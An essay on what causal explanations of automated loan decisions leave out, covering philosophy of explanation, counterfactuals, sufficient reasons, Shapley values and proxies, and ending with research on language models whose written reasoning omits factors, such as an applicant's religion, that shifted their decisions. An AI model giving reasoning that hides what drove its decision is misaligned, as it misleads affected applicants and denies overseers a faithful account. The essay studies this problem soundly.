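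Lewis and Peter Lipton both tried to specify more exactly what a contrastive explanation, an answer to "why this rather than that?", must contain. Lewis asks for information about the event's causal history that would not also have applied if the alternative had happened. For example, he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. It would be wrong to answer that he likes places with good friends and good philosophy, because that would also have helped cause a visit to Oxford.

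Lipton replied in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that this condition is too weak. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still meet the condition, because it would not have contributed to a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne. P's lender could exploit the same weakness by saying "your contract was short". The short contract would not have contributed to an acceptance, so this explanation meets Lewis's condition even though a longer contract would not have helped.

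Lipton holds that to explain why something happened in one case and not in another, we must cite a cause in the first case that has no counterpart in the second. Suppose Jones develops paresis, a late complication that few people with syphilis get. His syphilis explains why he has paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, does not, but it doesn't explain why Jones has paresis and Doe, who also had syphilis, does not.

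This makes the choice of comparison important. The woman under Rule A can ask why the bank refused her and accepted a man with the same income. Income can't explain the difference, which leaves only her sex. P can't make a similar comparison, because everyone the system accepts under Rule B differs from P in two ways, by having a long contract and by being outside the ethnic group. The lender can mention whichever difference it likes.

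### How specific a cause should be

In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include everything that mattered and nothing else. His example is Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red patches. "The patch was red" explains her peck better than "the patch was scarlet". It is also better than "the patch was coloured", which suggests that blue would have worked.

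McDonnell compares P's short contract to the scarlet patch because each explanation leaves out something else that would have had the same effect. By this comparison, the counterpart of "red" is "having a short contract or belonging to the ethnic group". This is the condition in Rule B, and stating it would tell P everything.

It isn't clear, though, that such a condition can be a cause. Lewis denies that having either one property or another is an event. If someone strikes a match in the evening, the striking helps to light it, but there is no further event of the match having been either struck in the evening or twirled in the morning. The program that adds up points does better here, because it has a real state that fits the outcome precisely, a score of at least one. But although the explanation "your application scored one or more" is perfectly proportional, it is of no use to P because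 it doesn't mention the contract or ethnicity.

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens offers a procedure for finding the factors that made a difference to an outcome. He starts with true statements about the causes that together guarantee the outcome and follow the process that actually produced it. He then removes or weakens each statement as far as possible while those that remain still guarantee the outcome. The factors that remain made a difference. The gravity of Mars, for example, slightly affects a rock flying towards a window, but the window would break without it, so Mars does not belong in the explanation.

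Under Rule A, we can't remove either the applicant's income or her sex, so a lender that doesn't mention her sex leaves out something that made a difference. Under Rule B, the short contract guarantees the refusal by itself, so we can remove ethnicity. Under Rule C, low income and high debt together guarantee the refusal, so we can remove sex. Hempel's theory gave the same verdicts, except that Strevens can refuse to count ethnicity as an explanation when the program never checked it.

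### Woodward on control and stability

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward treats a cause as something that one could in principle manipulate to change the effect. An explanation describes how the effect would change under such manipulations, which he calls interventions. It must answer at least one question about what would have happened if things had been different, and it improves as it answers more of them. Woodward's standard is a matter of degree, like Lewis's and Railton's, but it measures something more directly useful to an applicant. A lender who says only that P's contract was short has not said what would have happened with a longer one.

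Some causes have their effects only in very particular circumstances. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006), Woodward discusses an example from Lewis, who writes a reference that gets someone a job in another town. The person meets a future spouse there, and they have children and grandchildren who would not otherwise have existed. The reference is a cause of the grandchildren's lives, and also of their deaths, but only because many other things happened as they did. By contrast, shooting someone through the heart at close range leads to death in almost any circumstances. In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021), Yao applies a related idea of Woodward's to AI systems, that it is better for explanations to cite causal relationships that would continue to hold if the background circumstances changed.

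### McDonnell's remedies

McDonnell draws three pieces of advice from this literature: put the question as "why X rather than Y?", state what would have to change to get Y, and prefer robust causes, which would still have led to the effect in many other circumstances. He illustrates the first two with P's refusal and the third with Q, whom the lender offers less money at a worse rate than Q had hoped for. Q could spend less, pay off a debt or get a longer contract, and it matters to Q whether one of these would be enough or all are necessary.

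Suppose P asks, "Why did the system reject me rather than accept me?" McDonnell argues that the answer can't just be that P had a short contract, because a longer one would not have led to acceptance. Under his condition, which is stricter than Lewis's, the answer must state something whose absence would have brought about the alternative. Under Rule B, only the answer that P had a short contract and belonged to the ethnic group meets this condition, so answering the question properly reveals the backup cause.

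Under Rule A, a higher income would have led to acceptance, so "your income was low" fully answers the woman's question without mentioning her sex. The same is true under Rule C. The question does rule out one bad answer there, her debt, because the system would still have refused her if she had paid it off. But the lender can still cite her income.

McDonnell's advice about interventions can be read in two ways. If the lender only has to state one set of changes that would have worked, the results are the same as for the contrastive question. If it has to state every smallest set, the problematic factor appears under all three rules.

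| Rule | Smallest changes that lead to acceptance |
|---|---|
| A | a higher income; or a different sex |
| B | a longer contract together with a different ethnicity |
| C | a higher income; or a lower debt together with a different sex |

His phrase "the interventions required" fits Rule B, which requires both changes, but not Rule A, where either change is enough. A lender that regards its letters as advice also has an excuse for giving the shorter answer. As McDonnell remarks, it is absurd to tell P to change ethnicity, and an applicant who only wants to know what to do next loses nothing if the lender leaves ethnicity out of its answer under Rule A or C.

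Robustness gives a different pattern. McDonnell measures a cause's robustness by the range of situations in which the cause is present and the effect still occurs. For the loan rules, we can measure this by holding the cited factor fixed, varying the others, and counting the refusals.

| Rule | Cited factor | Refusals among the possible variations |
|---|---|---|
| A | low income | 1 of 2 |
| B | short contract | 2 of 2 |
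| C | low income | 3 of 4 |
| C | high debt | 2 of 4 |
| C | low income and high debt | 2 of 2 |

Under Rule B, a short contract leads to a refusal whatever the applicant's ethnicity. This makes it as robust as a cause can be, so a lender that prefers robust causes has no reason to mention anything else. Preferring robust causes is more helpful under Rule A. Low income leads to a refusal in only one of the two variations, so the lender has to add that the applicant is a woman to find a more robust cause. Under Rule C, however, the system refuses everyone who has both low income and high debt, so the lender can cite these together and keep her sex hidden.

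The contrastive question and the preference for robust causes therefore succeed on different rules. An answer to the question has to state changes that would have been enough for acceptance, while a perfectly robust cause is one that was enough for a refusal. Under Rule A, a refusal takes two features, so changing one is enough for acceptance and the lender can answer the question without mentioning the other. Under Rule B, a single feature is enough for a refusal, so the lender can cite it as a robust cause without mentioning the other. Both approaches fail under Rule C, because income is an innocent answer to the question and income with debt is an innocent robust cause.

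These results depend on how we define robustness. Woodward's idea of stability, as Yao reports it, concerns whether the causal relationship, including the difference the cause makes, continues to hold. Under Rule B, the length of the contract makes a difference only to people outside the ethnic group, which counts against citing it to P. Under Rule A, income makes a difference only to women, which counts against citing income alone. But under Rule C, income makes a difference to everyone except men with little debt, so it still looks like a fairly stable cause.

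Judgments of robustness also depend on which variations we include. If all of a bank's customers were women, low income would always lead to a refusal under Rule A, and the bank could call that link perfectly robust. The same problem arose with Yablo's pigeon, because whether "scarlet" misleads anyone depends on which patches are in the laboratory.

### Whether causes alone can settle the matter

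Only the full list of smallest changes exposed the problematic factor under every rule, and nobody had to decide which factors were problematic to write it. This is the best argument for a purely causal standard of completeness. The lender gives all the ways the decision could have gone differently, and applicants, courts and journalists judge them by whatever norms they accept. A lender that chooses which factors to mention is, in effect, judging its own conduct. It may also work from a list of protected features that omits proxies such as postcodes.

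Asher and colleagues point out that real systems can use hundreds or even thousands of features, and that a complete set of counterfactuals might be too large for anyone to grasp. So the lender has to leave some features out, and a purely causal standard doesn't help it choose which ones.

Another lender might refuse a loan if the applicant's income is low and interest rates are high. This rule has the same table as Rule A, with interest rates in place of sex, and both conditions are but-for causes of the refusal. A letter that mentions only the applicant's income omits one of the two causes, just as the bank's letter to the woman does. Yet few people would call it misleading, since everyone who applied that week faced the same interest rates. Someone who looks only at the causal structure has to judge the two letters the same way.

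A defender of causal accounts can reply that the letters' readers want to know different things. Lewis would say this, as would Asher and colleagues, who base their theory on it. They argue that people ask for an explanation when their beliefs did not lead them to expect what happened, and that a good explanation has to resolve this puzzle. The woman may have known that income mattered but thought €50,000 was enough, in which case learning that she needed €100,000 resolves her puzzle. Or she may have overlooked a relevant feature. If she thinks the bank considers only her finances, the explanation has to describe a change in something else that would have got her the loan with the same finances. Under Rule A, that can only be her sex.

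Applied strictly, this makes the same letter adequate for one woman and inadequate for another whom the bank treated identically. Asher and colleagues reject that result. They also require the explanation to reveal any prejudicial factor that affects the person, because an answer can resolve her puzzle and still mislead her. Roughly, it has to include a case in which the prejudicial factor is gone and she gets the loan. If that case must also be one of the smallest changes in the table above, her explanation mentions her sex under Rules A and C, and P's mentions ethnicity under Rule B. The other lender may leave out interest rates. But someone first has to decide which factors are prejudicial, and information about the program can't settle that.

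Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also argues that naming a factor that made a difference is often not enough. In her example, a lender rejects a mortgage application and tells the applicant that her lack of a long loan history made a difference. That may be all the applicant needs to improve her chances next time. To judge whether the decision was fair, she also needs to know why loan history counts and whether the lender applies its criteria equally to everyone. Loan history might indicate that people use credit responsibly, or it might count only because it correlates with wealth. One of Taylor's examples of unfairness is requiring a higher salary from one candidate than from another, as Rule A does for women.

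Taylor's argument shows that the hearer's purpose matters, but purpose alone doesn't seem to explain when an omission is a fault. A lender that writes to thousands of people can't know what puzzles each of them, and some will never have thought about discrimination. Nor does a lender wrong an applicant by leaving interest rates out of its letter, even if they fascinate her, unless she asked about them. But all the readers are entitled to assume that their sex and ethnicity played no part in the decision. That entitlement comes from a norm about lending, and it gives the lender a reason to correct the assumption when it is false, even for people who haven't asked.

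Relying on norms creates problems. If one country lets lenders consider age and another forbids it, the same letter can be adequate in the first and misleading in the second. A lender could also misapply the norm, reasoning that because ethnicity must not count in the decision, it should be left out of the explanation. And a norm can't show that the factor it forbids had any influence. If a lender rejects an applicant because her district floods, she may suspect that her ethnicity was the reason, and only the causal facts can show that it wasn't. Salmon's objection to van Fraassen therefore seems right here too. The causal facts determine which factors an explanation could mention, and the hearer's purpose and the norms that protect her determine which omissions are faults.

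It may be impossible to meet this combined standard for some systems. Taylor notes that when a system is complex and opaque, it is often unclear whether anyone can reliably identify the factors that made a difference, let alone the reasons for using them. She recommends judging such systems by the outcomes of their decisions instead.

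## What explanation methods for classifiers leave out

When a lender uses a complex classifier, there is no short rule that shows why an applicant was refused, so the lender relies on software to produce the reasons. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, sorts the usual methods into three groups. Some score each feature for its influence, some compare the case with a similar one, and some state a rule that was sufficient for the decision. He argues that all of them try to answer the causal question of why the model made one prediction rather than another. The three loan rules are simple enough that we can apply a method from each group by hand and see when it leaves out the applicant's sex or ethnicity.

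### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a smallest change to the applicant's record that would have reversed the decision. The software searches for the closest record that the classifier would accept, measuring distance by, for example, the number of entries that differ. It then reports how that record differs from the applicant's. The software only has to submit records and receive the decisions, so the method works even if nobody understands the classifier's inner workings. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), a 2017 proposal made this the standard way in machine learning to explain decisions to the people they affect.

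Under Rule A, the software may return either income or sex, depending on how it measures distance and where it starts searching. If it treats an extra €50,000 as a smaller change than a different sex, it will always return income. Under Rule B, it has to report both the contract and ethnicity. Under Rule C, software that measures distance by the number of changed entries will always report income, because the only alternative requires changing two entries, debt and sex.

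Researchers who want counterfactuals to serve as advice often restrict the search to features that people can change. Huang and Grote point out that this doesn't help people who want to challenge a decision, because the features that should not have counted, such as race, gender and age, tend to be hard to change. If the search can't vary sex or ethnicity, the software reports income under Rules A and C. Under Rule B it finds no counterfactual, because the system refuses everyone of P's ethnicity. A careless lender would then turn to another kind of explanation instead of investigating why the search failed, as a careful lender would.

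### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of the applicant's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Software can find one by starting with the applicant's whole record and going through the features in turn. It lets each feature take any value and checks whether the classifier would still refuse every applicant who matches the remaining features. If so, it drops the feature, and otherwise it keeps it. The features left at the end are a sufficient reason. Because the check covers every possible matching applicant, the software needs a logical description of the classifier rather than the results of a few test applications.

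Whoever chooses the order in which the software tries to drop features can decide whether the explanation mentions the applicant's sex. Suppose the software starts with sex under Rule C. It drops sex, because the system refuses anyone with a low income and high debt. It then has to keep debt, because a man with a low income and little debt would get the loan, and it has to keep income too. The sufficient reason is low income and high debt. If the software starts with debt instead, it drops debt, and the sufficient reason is low income and being a woman.

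There are also two sufficient reasons under Rule B, the short contract and ethnicity, and the lender can give P only the first, as the lender in McDonnell's example does. Under Rule A, the only sufficient reason is low income together with being a woman, so a lender using this method can't leave out her sex.

### Why the two methods hide different things

The table puts the smallest changes listed earlier next to the sufficient reasons. A change counts as smallest here if no part of it would have been enough on its own. Changing both debt and sex therefore counts under Rule C, even though it alters more entries than changing income does.

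| Rule | Smallest changes that reverse the refusal | Sufficient reasons for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A | income; or sex | low income and being a woman |
| B | contract and ethnicity | short contract; or ethnicity |
| C | income; or debt and sex | low income and high debt; or low income and being a woman |

Either column determines the other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove this in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* using hitting sets. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in some collection. The sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the smallest hitting sets of the changes that would reverse it, and vice versa. Under Rule C, for example, a hitting set of "income" and "debt and sex" must contain income and either debt or sex. The smallest such sets are the two sufficient reasons in the last row.

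The proof draws on older work on fault diagnosis, but the idea is simple. If some features guarantee a refusal, a change that leaves them all alone can't lead to an acceptance, so every successful change must alter at least one of them. Conversely, if every successful change alters at least one feature in a set, then no change that leaves the whole set alone can reverse the decision, so the set guarantees the refusal.

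This tells us when a lender can keep a protected feature out of a single explanation:

- It can find a counterfactual that leaves out protected features unless those features guarantee the refusal by themselves.
- It can find a sufficient reason that leaves them out unless changing protected features alone would reverse the refusal.

Under Rule B, P's ethnicity guarantees a refusal, so every counterfactual has to include it. Under Rule A, changing the woman's sex would get her the loan, so every sufficient reason has to include it. Rule C meets neither condition, so the lender can hide her sex with either method. A rule that simply refused all women would meet both conditions, and the lender couldn't hide her sex with either method.

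A lender that gives a full list has no such freedom. The full list of sufficient reasons and the full list of smallest changes mention the same features. Ignatiev and colleagues also note that changing a feature by itself would reverse a decision exactly when that feature appears in every sufficient reason. So a woman who sees her sex in every sufficient reason for her rejection can conclude that she would have got the loan as a man.

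A lender using a real classifier can have far more explanations to choose from. Ignatiev and colleagues trained models made of many small decision trees on six public datasets and listed every sufficient reason and every smallest change for each decision. With a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, each decision had on average 59 sufficient reasons and 67 smallest changes, so someone who receives one explanation typically sees a very small part of the list. With another set of lending records, each decision had only about two of each.

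### Shapley values

Attribution methods give each feature a number. The best-known one, SHAP, estimates Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members.

To explain a refusal, the Shapley method starts with a reference applicant whom the system accepts. It replaces that applicant's features with the real applicant's, one at a time, and gives all the credit to the feature whose replacement turns the acceptance into a refusal. It repeats this for every possible order of replacement, and each feature's Shapley value is its average credit. Let v(S) be 1 if the system refuses someone with the real applicant's values for the features in S and the reference values for the rest, and 0 if it accepts them. The Shapley value of feature i is then the average, over all orders, of v(S with i added) minus v(S), where S is the set of features that come before i.

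Suppose the reference applicant has none of the features that the rule penalises. Rule C involves three features, which gives six orders.

| Order of replacement | Feature that turns acceptance into refusal |
|---|---|
| income, debt, sex | debt |
| income, sex, debt | sex |
| debt, income, sex | income |
| debt, sex, income | income |
| sex, income, debt | income |
| sex, debt, income | income |

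Income gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its value is 2/3, while debt and sex get 1/6 each. The second replacement always causes the refusal under Rule A, and the first always causes it under Rule B. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so each has a value of 1/2 under both rules.

| Rule | Can one counterfactual leave out the protected feature? | Can one sufficient reason leave it out? | Shapley values |
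|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | income 1/2, sex 1/2 |
| B | no | yes | contract 1/2, ethnicity 1/2 |
| C | yes | yes | income 2/3, debt 1/6, sex 1/6 |

With this reference applicant, the protected feature gets a positive score under every rule, so a lender that publishes all the scores reveals that the feature affected the decision. But the scores don't show how. The woman under Rule A would get the loan if her income were higher, while P would not get it even with a longer contract, yet both see the total score split equally between two features.

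Ignatiev and colleagues found a similar gap in an experiment with images. They trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes, and SHAP marked pixels all over the image as important without making clear why. They then looked for the smallest changes that would reverse the classification. Changing one pixel near the edge was often enough, while pixels in the middle had to be changed in pairs. The fakes often had a few grey pixels at the edge, and the classifier was relying on this defect. SHAP had highlighted the edge pixels too, but its scores didn't show that changing just one could reverse the classification.

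People usually see only the features with the highest scores, which can leave out the protected feature. Under Rule C, debt and sex tie for second place, so a lender that names two features can name debt and omit sex. Sex can also get a much lower score. For example, a rule might refuse a loan if income is low and the applicant has high debt, has a short contract, has recently missed a payment or is a woman. For a woman with all of these features, income gets 4/5 and each of the others gets 1/20. A letter listing the top three features can leave out her sex without misreporting any score. But if she pays off the debt, finds a permanent job and stops missing payments, the system will still refuse her on the same income because she is a woman.

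The scores also depend on which reference records SHAP uses. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that SHAP fills in the missing features from these records and averages the results, and that a different set gives a different quantity to estimate. Under Rule A, if half the reference applicants are women and all have high incomes, income gets 3/4 and sex gets 1/4. If all the reference applicants are women with high incomes, income gets 1 and sex gets 0. A bank whose past customers were mostly women could use them as the reference and publish correct scores that give sex little weight.

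When there are many features, software can't try every order, so it uses samples. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same decisions, usually with 100 reference records per run. In their main example, a credit model confidently rejects an applicant they call Alice. One run lists the loan size, her existing credit lines and the loan length as the top three features. Another run, with the same model and record, lists her savings, checking account and credit history. They found such disagreement to be widespread across four datasets and several kinds of model, even when the model was confident. Summarising the reference records into a few typical ones made the scores more stable, but could move them away from the scores based on the full data. A lender could rerun the software until a feature it would rather not mention drops out of the top three, and the resulting list would still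 be a genuine output of the method.

### Unbiased decisions by a biased classifier

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, set out what the full list of sufficient reasons reveals about discrimination. They use three definitions:

- The complete reason for a decision consists of all its sufficient reasons, joined by "or".
- A decision is biased if changing only protected features could have led to a different decision.
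- A classifier is biased if at least one of the decisions it could make is biased.

They prove that a decision is biased if and only if each of its sufficient reasons contains at least one protected feature (Theorem 4). If a sufficient reason contains no protected features, it still guarantees the decision after any change to them. If every sufficient reason contains one, the unprotected features alone can't guarantee the decision, so some change to the protected features would alter it.

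They also prove that a classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature (Theorem 5). Their example is a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich town. Sex and home town are protected. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. One sufficient reason for admitting her is her grades and the exam. It contains no protected feature, so the decision is unbiased. Another sufficient reason is her grades and her home town, so the classifier is biased.

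An unbiased decision can prove a classifier biased. In Darwiche and Hirth's example, good grades and a rich home town are together a sufficient reason for admission. Sufficient reasons contain nothing superfluous, so good grades alone can't guarantee admission, and the college must reject someone who has them. One such applicant, Nancy, failed the exam and comes from a less wealthy town. Heather differs from Nancy only in coming from a rich town, and she is admitted. The classifier is therefore biased, because a protected feature alone changes its decision.

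The woman's refusal under Rule A is a biased decision. The refusals under Rules B and C are unbiased, because each has a clean sufficient reason, but the classifiers are biased. This description fits P's case awkwardly, because if the program adds up points, there is as much reason to call ethnicity a cause of the refusal as there is to call the contract one. Darwiche and Hirth consider only which decisions a classifier makes, not how it makes them. Calling P's refusal unbiased therefore means only that the system would also have refused someone of another ethnicity with the same contract, not that ethnicity played no part.

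An auditor who checks only whether past decisions were biased could therefore miss the problem. Suppose every applicant from the ethnic group so far had a short contract. Then none of the refusals were biased, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. But the full list of sufficient reasons for any one of those refusals would include ethnicity, showing that the next applicant from the group with a long contract will face discrimination.

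The first theorem also covers protected features that matter only in combination. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich town. The college would still have admitted him if he had been a woman or if he had come from a poorer town, but not if both had been true. Each of his sufficient reasons contains a protected feature, so his admission is biased, although changing one feature at a time would not reveal the bias. Huang and Grote describe the reverse case. A job applicant would not have got an interview as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but would have got one as a white man. They argue that this is enough to challenge the decision as discriminatory.

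The same thing can happen when only one of the two features is protected. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, use the formula "(x or y) and z" to show that two features can make a difference together even when neither does alone. The formula is Rule C if x stands for high debt, y for being a woman and z for low income.

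Darwiche and Hirth define "because" so that a decision is made because of a set of features only if that set is its only sufficient reason. The bank using Rule A would have to say "because your income is low and you are a woman". The lender using Rule B could not say "because your contract is short", since there is a second sufficient reason. This definition is much narrower than ordinary usage, and narrower than the accounts of causation on which P's contract was a cause. But a lender that followed it could never use "because" to hide a backup cause.

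All these results depend on having every sufficient reason, and a list of the classifier's rules may not include them all. Suppose a system refuses new customers with low incomes, and also refuses existing customers who are women. A new customer who is a woman with a low income meets only the first rule, which doesn't mention sex. But having a low income and being a woman is also a sufficient reason, because the first rule refuses such a customer if she is new and the second refuses her if she is not. Of the two reasons for refusing her, only this one proves the classifier biased. Darwiche and Hirth warn that some earlier algorithms can miss reasons of this kind, because they look for just enough reasons to describe the whole classifier.

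*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) shows that the complete reason also yields the smallest changes that would reverse a decision. In its example, another college admits Luna, and all four sufficient reasons for the decision include her rich home town. The college would have rejected her if she had come from a poorer town, or if she had both failed the exam and had poor grades. It could leave out the town by telling her only about the exam and her grades, just as the bank under Rule A can tell the woman only about her income. It couldn't do this if it gave her a sufficient reason.

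### Three ways in which a counterfactual is partial

Asher and colleagues reach similar conclusions starting from counterfactuals. The bank tells the woman that she would have got the loan with an income of €100,000, and the paper distinguishes three ways in which this statement is incomplete.

The counterfactual is deductively incomplete because it doesn't state the conditions it takes for granted. Even with the higher income, she might not get the loan if she had a conviction for serious financial fraud. It is globally incomplete because it doesn't give all the conditions that lead to this outcome. The bank might treat a retiree on a fixed income differently from someone on the same salary at the start of a promising career. It is also locally incomplete because other changes would have reversed the same decision for the same woman. The first two gaps help keep counterfactuals short enough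 to understand. The third lets the bank choose a counterfactual that doesn't mention her sex.

Local incompleteness can arise whenever a decision is overdetermined, which they define as having more than one smallest change that would reverse it (Definition 4). Their test for a biased dependency on a prejudicial factor requires that changing the factor reverse the decision both for the applicant and for some altered version of the applicant (Definition 5). Under Rule A, for example, changing the woman's sex gets her the loan on €50,000 and would also do so on €60,000. The second condition presumably excludes one-off results. The complete explanation of how the applicant could have got the other outcome is the set of all true counterfactuals that lead to it (Definition 6).

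The refusal under Rule C is also overdetermined. For an applicant with high debt, changing her sex alone would not reverse the refusal, so the classifier shows no biased dependency in her case. The complete explanation still mentions her sex, just as it mentions ethnicity under Rule B, where only one change would reverse the refusal.

Local incompleteness therefore can't explain what went wrong with P's letter. P's lender had only one counterfactual to give, and it would have revealed the bias. The lender hid the bias by giving a sufficient reason instead. The bank in Asher and colleagues' example did the opposite, giving the woman a counterfactual when any sufficient reason would have mentioned her sex. A rule requiring lenders to use one of the two methods would prevent one of these omissions but permit the other.

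### Choosing among true explanations

Huang and Grote discuss what happens when the organisation that made a decision also chooses which counterfactual to disclose. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. If the software's distance measure makes the extra year of experience the smallest change, the software will report only that. Huang and Grote think Kenji should be able to use the counterfactual about race to challenge the decision, because there may be no good way to say which of two such different changes is smaller.

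They borrow the term "explanation hacking" for selecting the true explanations that suit the decision-maker. One proposed remedy is to give whichever explanation best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this doesn't go far enough for someone who wants to challenge the decision. Even if Kenji was rejected mainly for inexperience, he has grounds for a challenge if he would have got the job as a white man with the same record.

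*ExplAIner* (2026), another recent paper in logic, presents a query language in which a user who has one sufficient reason can ask for another that doesn't contain it. Under Rule B, a user who knows about the short contract would get ethnicity. Under Rule C, a user who has "low income and high debt" would get "low income and being a woman". Under Rule A, the query would return nothing, which would confirm that the first reason was the only one.

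*Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues, 2025) studies facets, which are elements that appear in some explanations of an observation but not in all of them. The paper is about reasoning from symptoms to hypotheses, but the idea also applies to classifiers. Sex is a facet of the sufficient reasons under Rule C, and ethnicity is one under Rule B, so in both cases a lender can give a sufficient reason that omits the protected feature. Under Rule A, sex is in the only sufficient reason, so it is not a facet and the lender can't omit it. An auditor could therefore check whether each protected feature appears in any sufficient reason, and whether it appears in all of them, without reading dozens of reasons per decision.

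Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, present a framework that answers questions of the form "Why P but not Q?" differently, by finding causes for both outcomes and comparing them. For the applicant under Rule B, any set of features that guarantees acceptance must include both a long contract and not belonging to the ethnic group. A comparison with such a set would bring up ethnicity even if the lender began with the contract.

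Having several explanations helps only if people use them, and *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports that people who saw several side by side often relied on just one.

### When the record doesn't contain the cause

All these methods explain a decision using the entries in the record, so even a complete list can miss a cause that the record doesn't contain. The lender that deleted ethnicity now refuses anyone with a short contract or an address in district 7 or 9, where everyone in the ethnic group lives. For an applicant in district 7 with a short contract, the contract and the address are each a sufficient reason. The smallest change is a longer contract and a different address, and the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 if the reference applicant has a long contract and lives elsewhere. None of these results includes ethnicity, although the system makes the same decisions about real applicants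 as it did under Rule B.

Darwiche and Hirth's theorems can expose this only if somebody marks the address as protected. Darwiche and Hirth include zip codes among their examples of protected features, and note that a feature may become protected after the classifier has been designed. Once the address is marked, the second theorem shows that the classifier is biased. But it gives the same result for a lender that avoids the two districts because they flood, since the theorem provides no way to check whether the address should be protected.

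A proxy can also be spread over several features. Suppose that districts 7 and 8 both have mixed populations, but the people who rent in district 7 are exactly the members of the ethnic group. A system that refuses everyone who rents in district 7 then refuses exactly that group. The applicant learns that she would have got the loan if she had owned her home, or if she had lived in district 8, and neither statement suggests ethnicity. An auditor who checks the features one by one may see no reason to mark district or home ownership as protected. Asher and colleagues still count ethnicity as a prejudicial factor here, even though the record doesn't include it. Nobody can find the combination that stands in for ethnicity without knowing who belongs to the group, and the lender deleted that information.

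Watson describes a more general ambiguity. People agree that an explanation should be faithful, but they may mean faithful to the model or to the process that produced the data. His example is a neural network trained to help decide which pneumonia patients needed urgent care. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the network predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. "Your risk is low because you have asthma" would be a correct account of the network's prediction, but it leaves out the intensive care that made their risk low. A hospital that used the network to decide who gets intensive care could end up withholding it from patients who especially need it.

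## What language models leave out when they explain themselves

A lender can also use a language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply, to make its decisions. Unlike a classifier, a language model can write its own explanations for them. Developers often have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and researchers call this text its chain of thought. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time, each based on all the text before it, so its answer can depend on this reasoning as well as on the loan application.

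When a language model writes out its reasoning before deciding on a loan application, anything in the application can affect the decision either directly or by changing the reasoning. In both cases, the text may not mention it. Suppose an applicant has a good credit score and a lot of debt, and a loan officer could reasonably stress either. If the applicant's religion makes the model more likely to stress the debt, the reasoning can leave out religion even when every sentence is accurate and the debt is a real cause of the refusal.

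Research on such omissions began with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which planted misleading cues in questions and found that models followed the cues but gave other reasons for their answers.

### One sentence about religion

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) describe a loan case of this kind in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, two versions of an application from a man called Miguel Garcia that differed only in one sentence about his religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio (his debt payments compared with his income) as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as a concern outweighed by his creditworthiness in the approval. It didn't give religion as a factor in either case.

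If a lender told Garcia that his debts were too high for his income, that would be true. With less debt, he would probably have got the loan. But he would apparently also have got it if the sentence about his religion had been different, just as the woman under Rule A would have got hers if she had been a man. His case is harder to detect than hers. Anyone who reads Rule A can see that sex matters, but in Garcia's case the debt-to-income ratio counts against the applicant in both versions, and religion affects only how heavily it counts. A real applicant sees only one version, so he can't compare the two and notice the difference.

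The researchers tested 2,500 pairs like Garcia's. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had reversed.

A single reversal is weak evidence that religion affected the decision, because the model's output is partly random and the same application can get different decisions on different runs. The researchers ran each version only once, so they used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs where both versions got the same decision and compares how many of the remaining pairs favoured each version. If religion made no difference, about half the reversals should favour each version.

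Suppose 350 of the 2,500 pairs reversed, which is within the 5% to 20% range the researchers observed across their experiments. A gap of 3.7 points would then mean that about 221 reversals favoured the minority religion and 129 went against it. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in a million times, close to the probability the paper reports. On these figures, religion clearly affected the model's decisions overall. But more than a third of the reversals went against the minority religion, so chance must account for many of the 350, and nobody can be sure that religion made the difference for Garcia.

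### The definition of an unverbalised bias

Arcuschin and colleagues call such a factor an unverbalised bias. To define it, they take an input x, such as a loan application, and a feature c, such as belonging to a minority religion. They write two versions of x, one that promotes the feature and one that removes or reverses it. D⁺ is the set of inputs for which the model accepts only the first version, and D⁻ is the set for which it accepts only the second. The feature is an unverbalised bias if:

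1. D⁺ and D⁻ differ in size by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test;
2. the model's reasoning cites the feature as a justification in at most 30% of the cases in D⁺ and D⁻ together.

Dismissing a fact, as in "the applicant's religion is not a factor", counts as citing it, but merely repeating it from the application doesn't. The 30% threshold allows for mistakes by the program that checks whether the model cites a factor. A factor can therefore qualify as unverbalised even if the model cites it in more than a quarter of the reversed cases.

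Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any feature that systematically shifts decisions, and they leave it to others to judge whether the feature should have counted. One bias they found favours job candidates who speak Spanish, which an employer might have a good reason to want. An unverbalised bias is therefore an omitted cause, but it is a problematic one only if some norm rules out using that feature.

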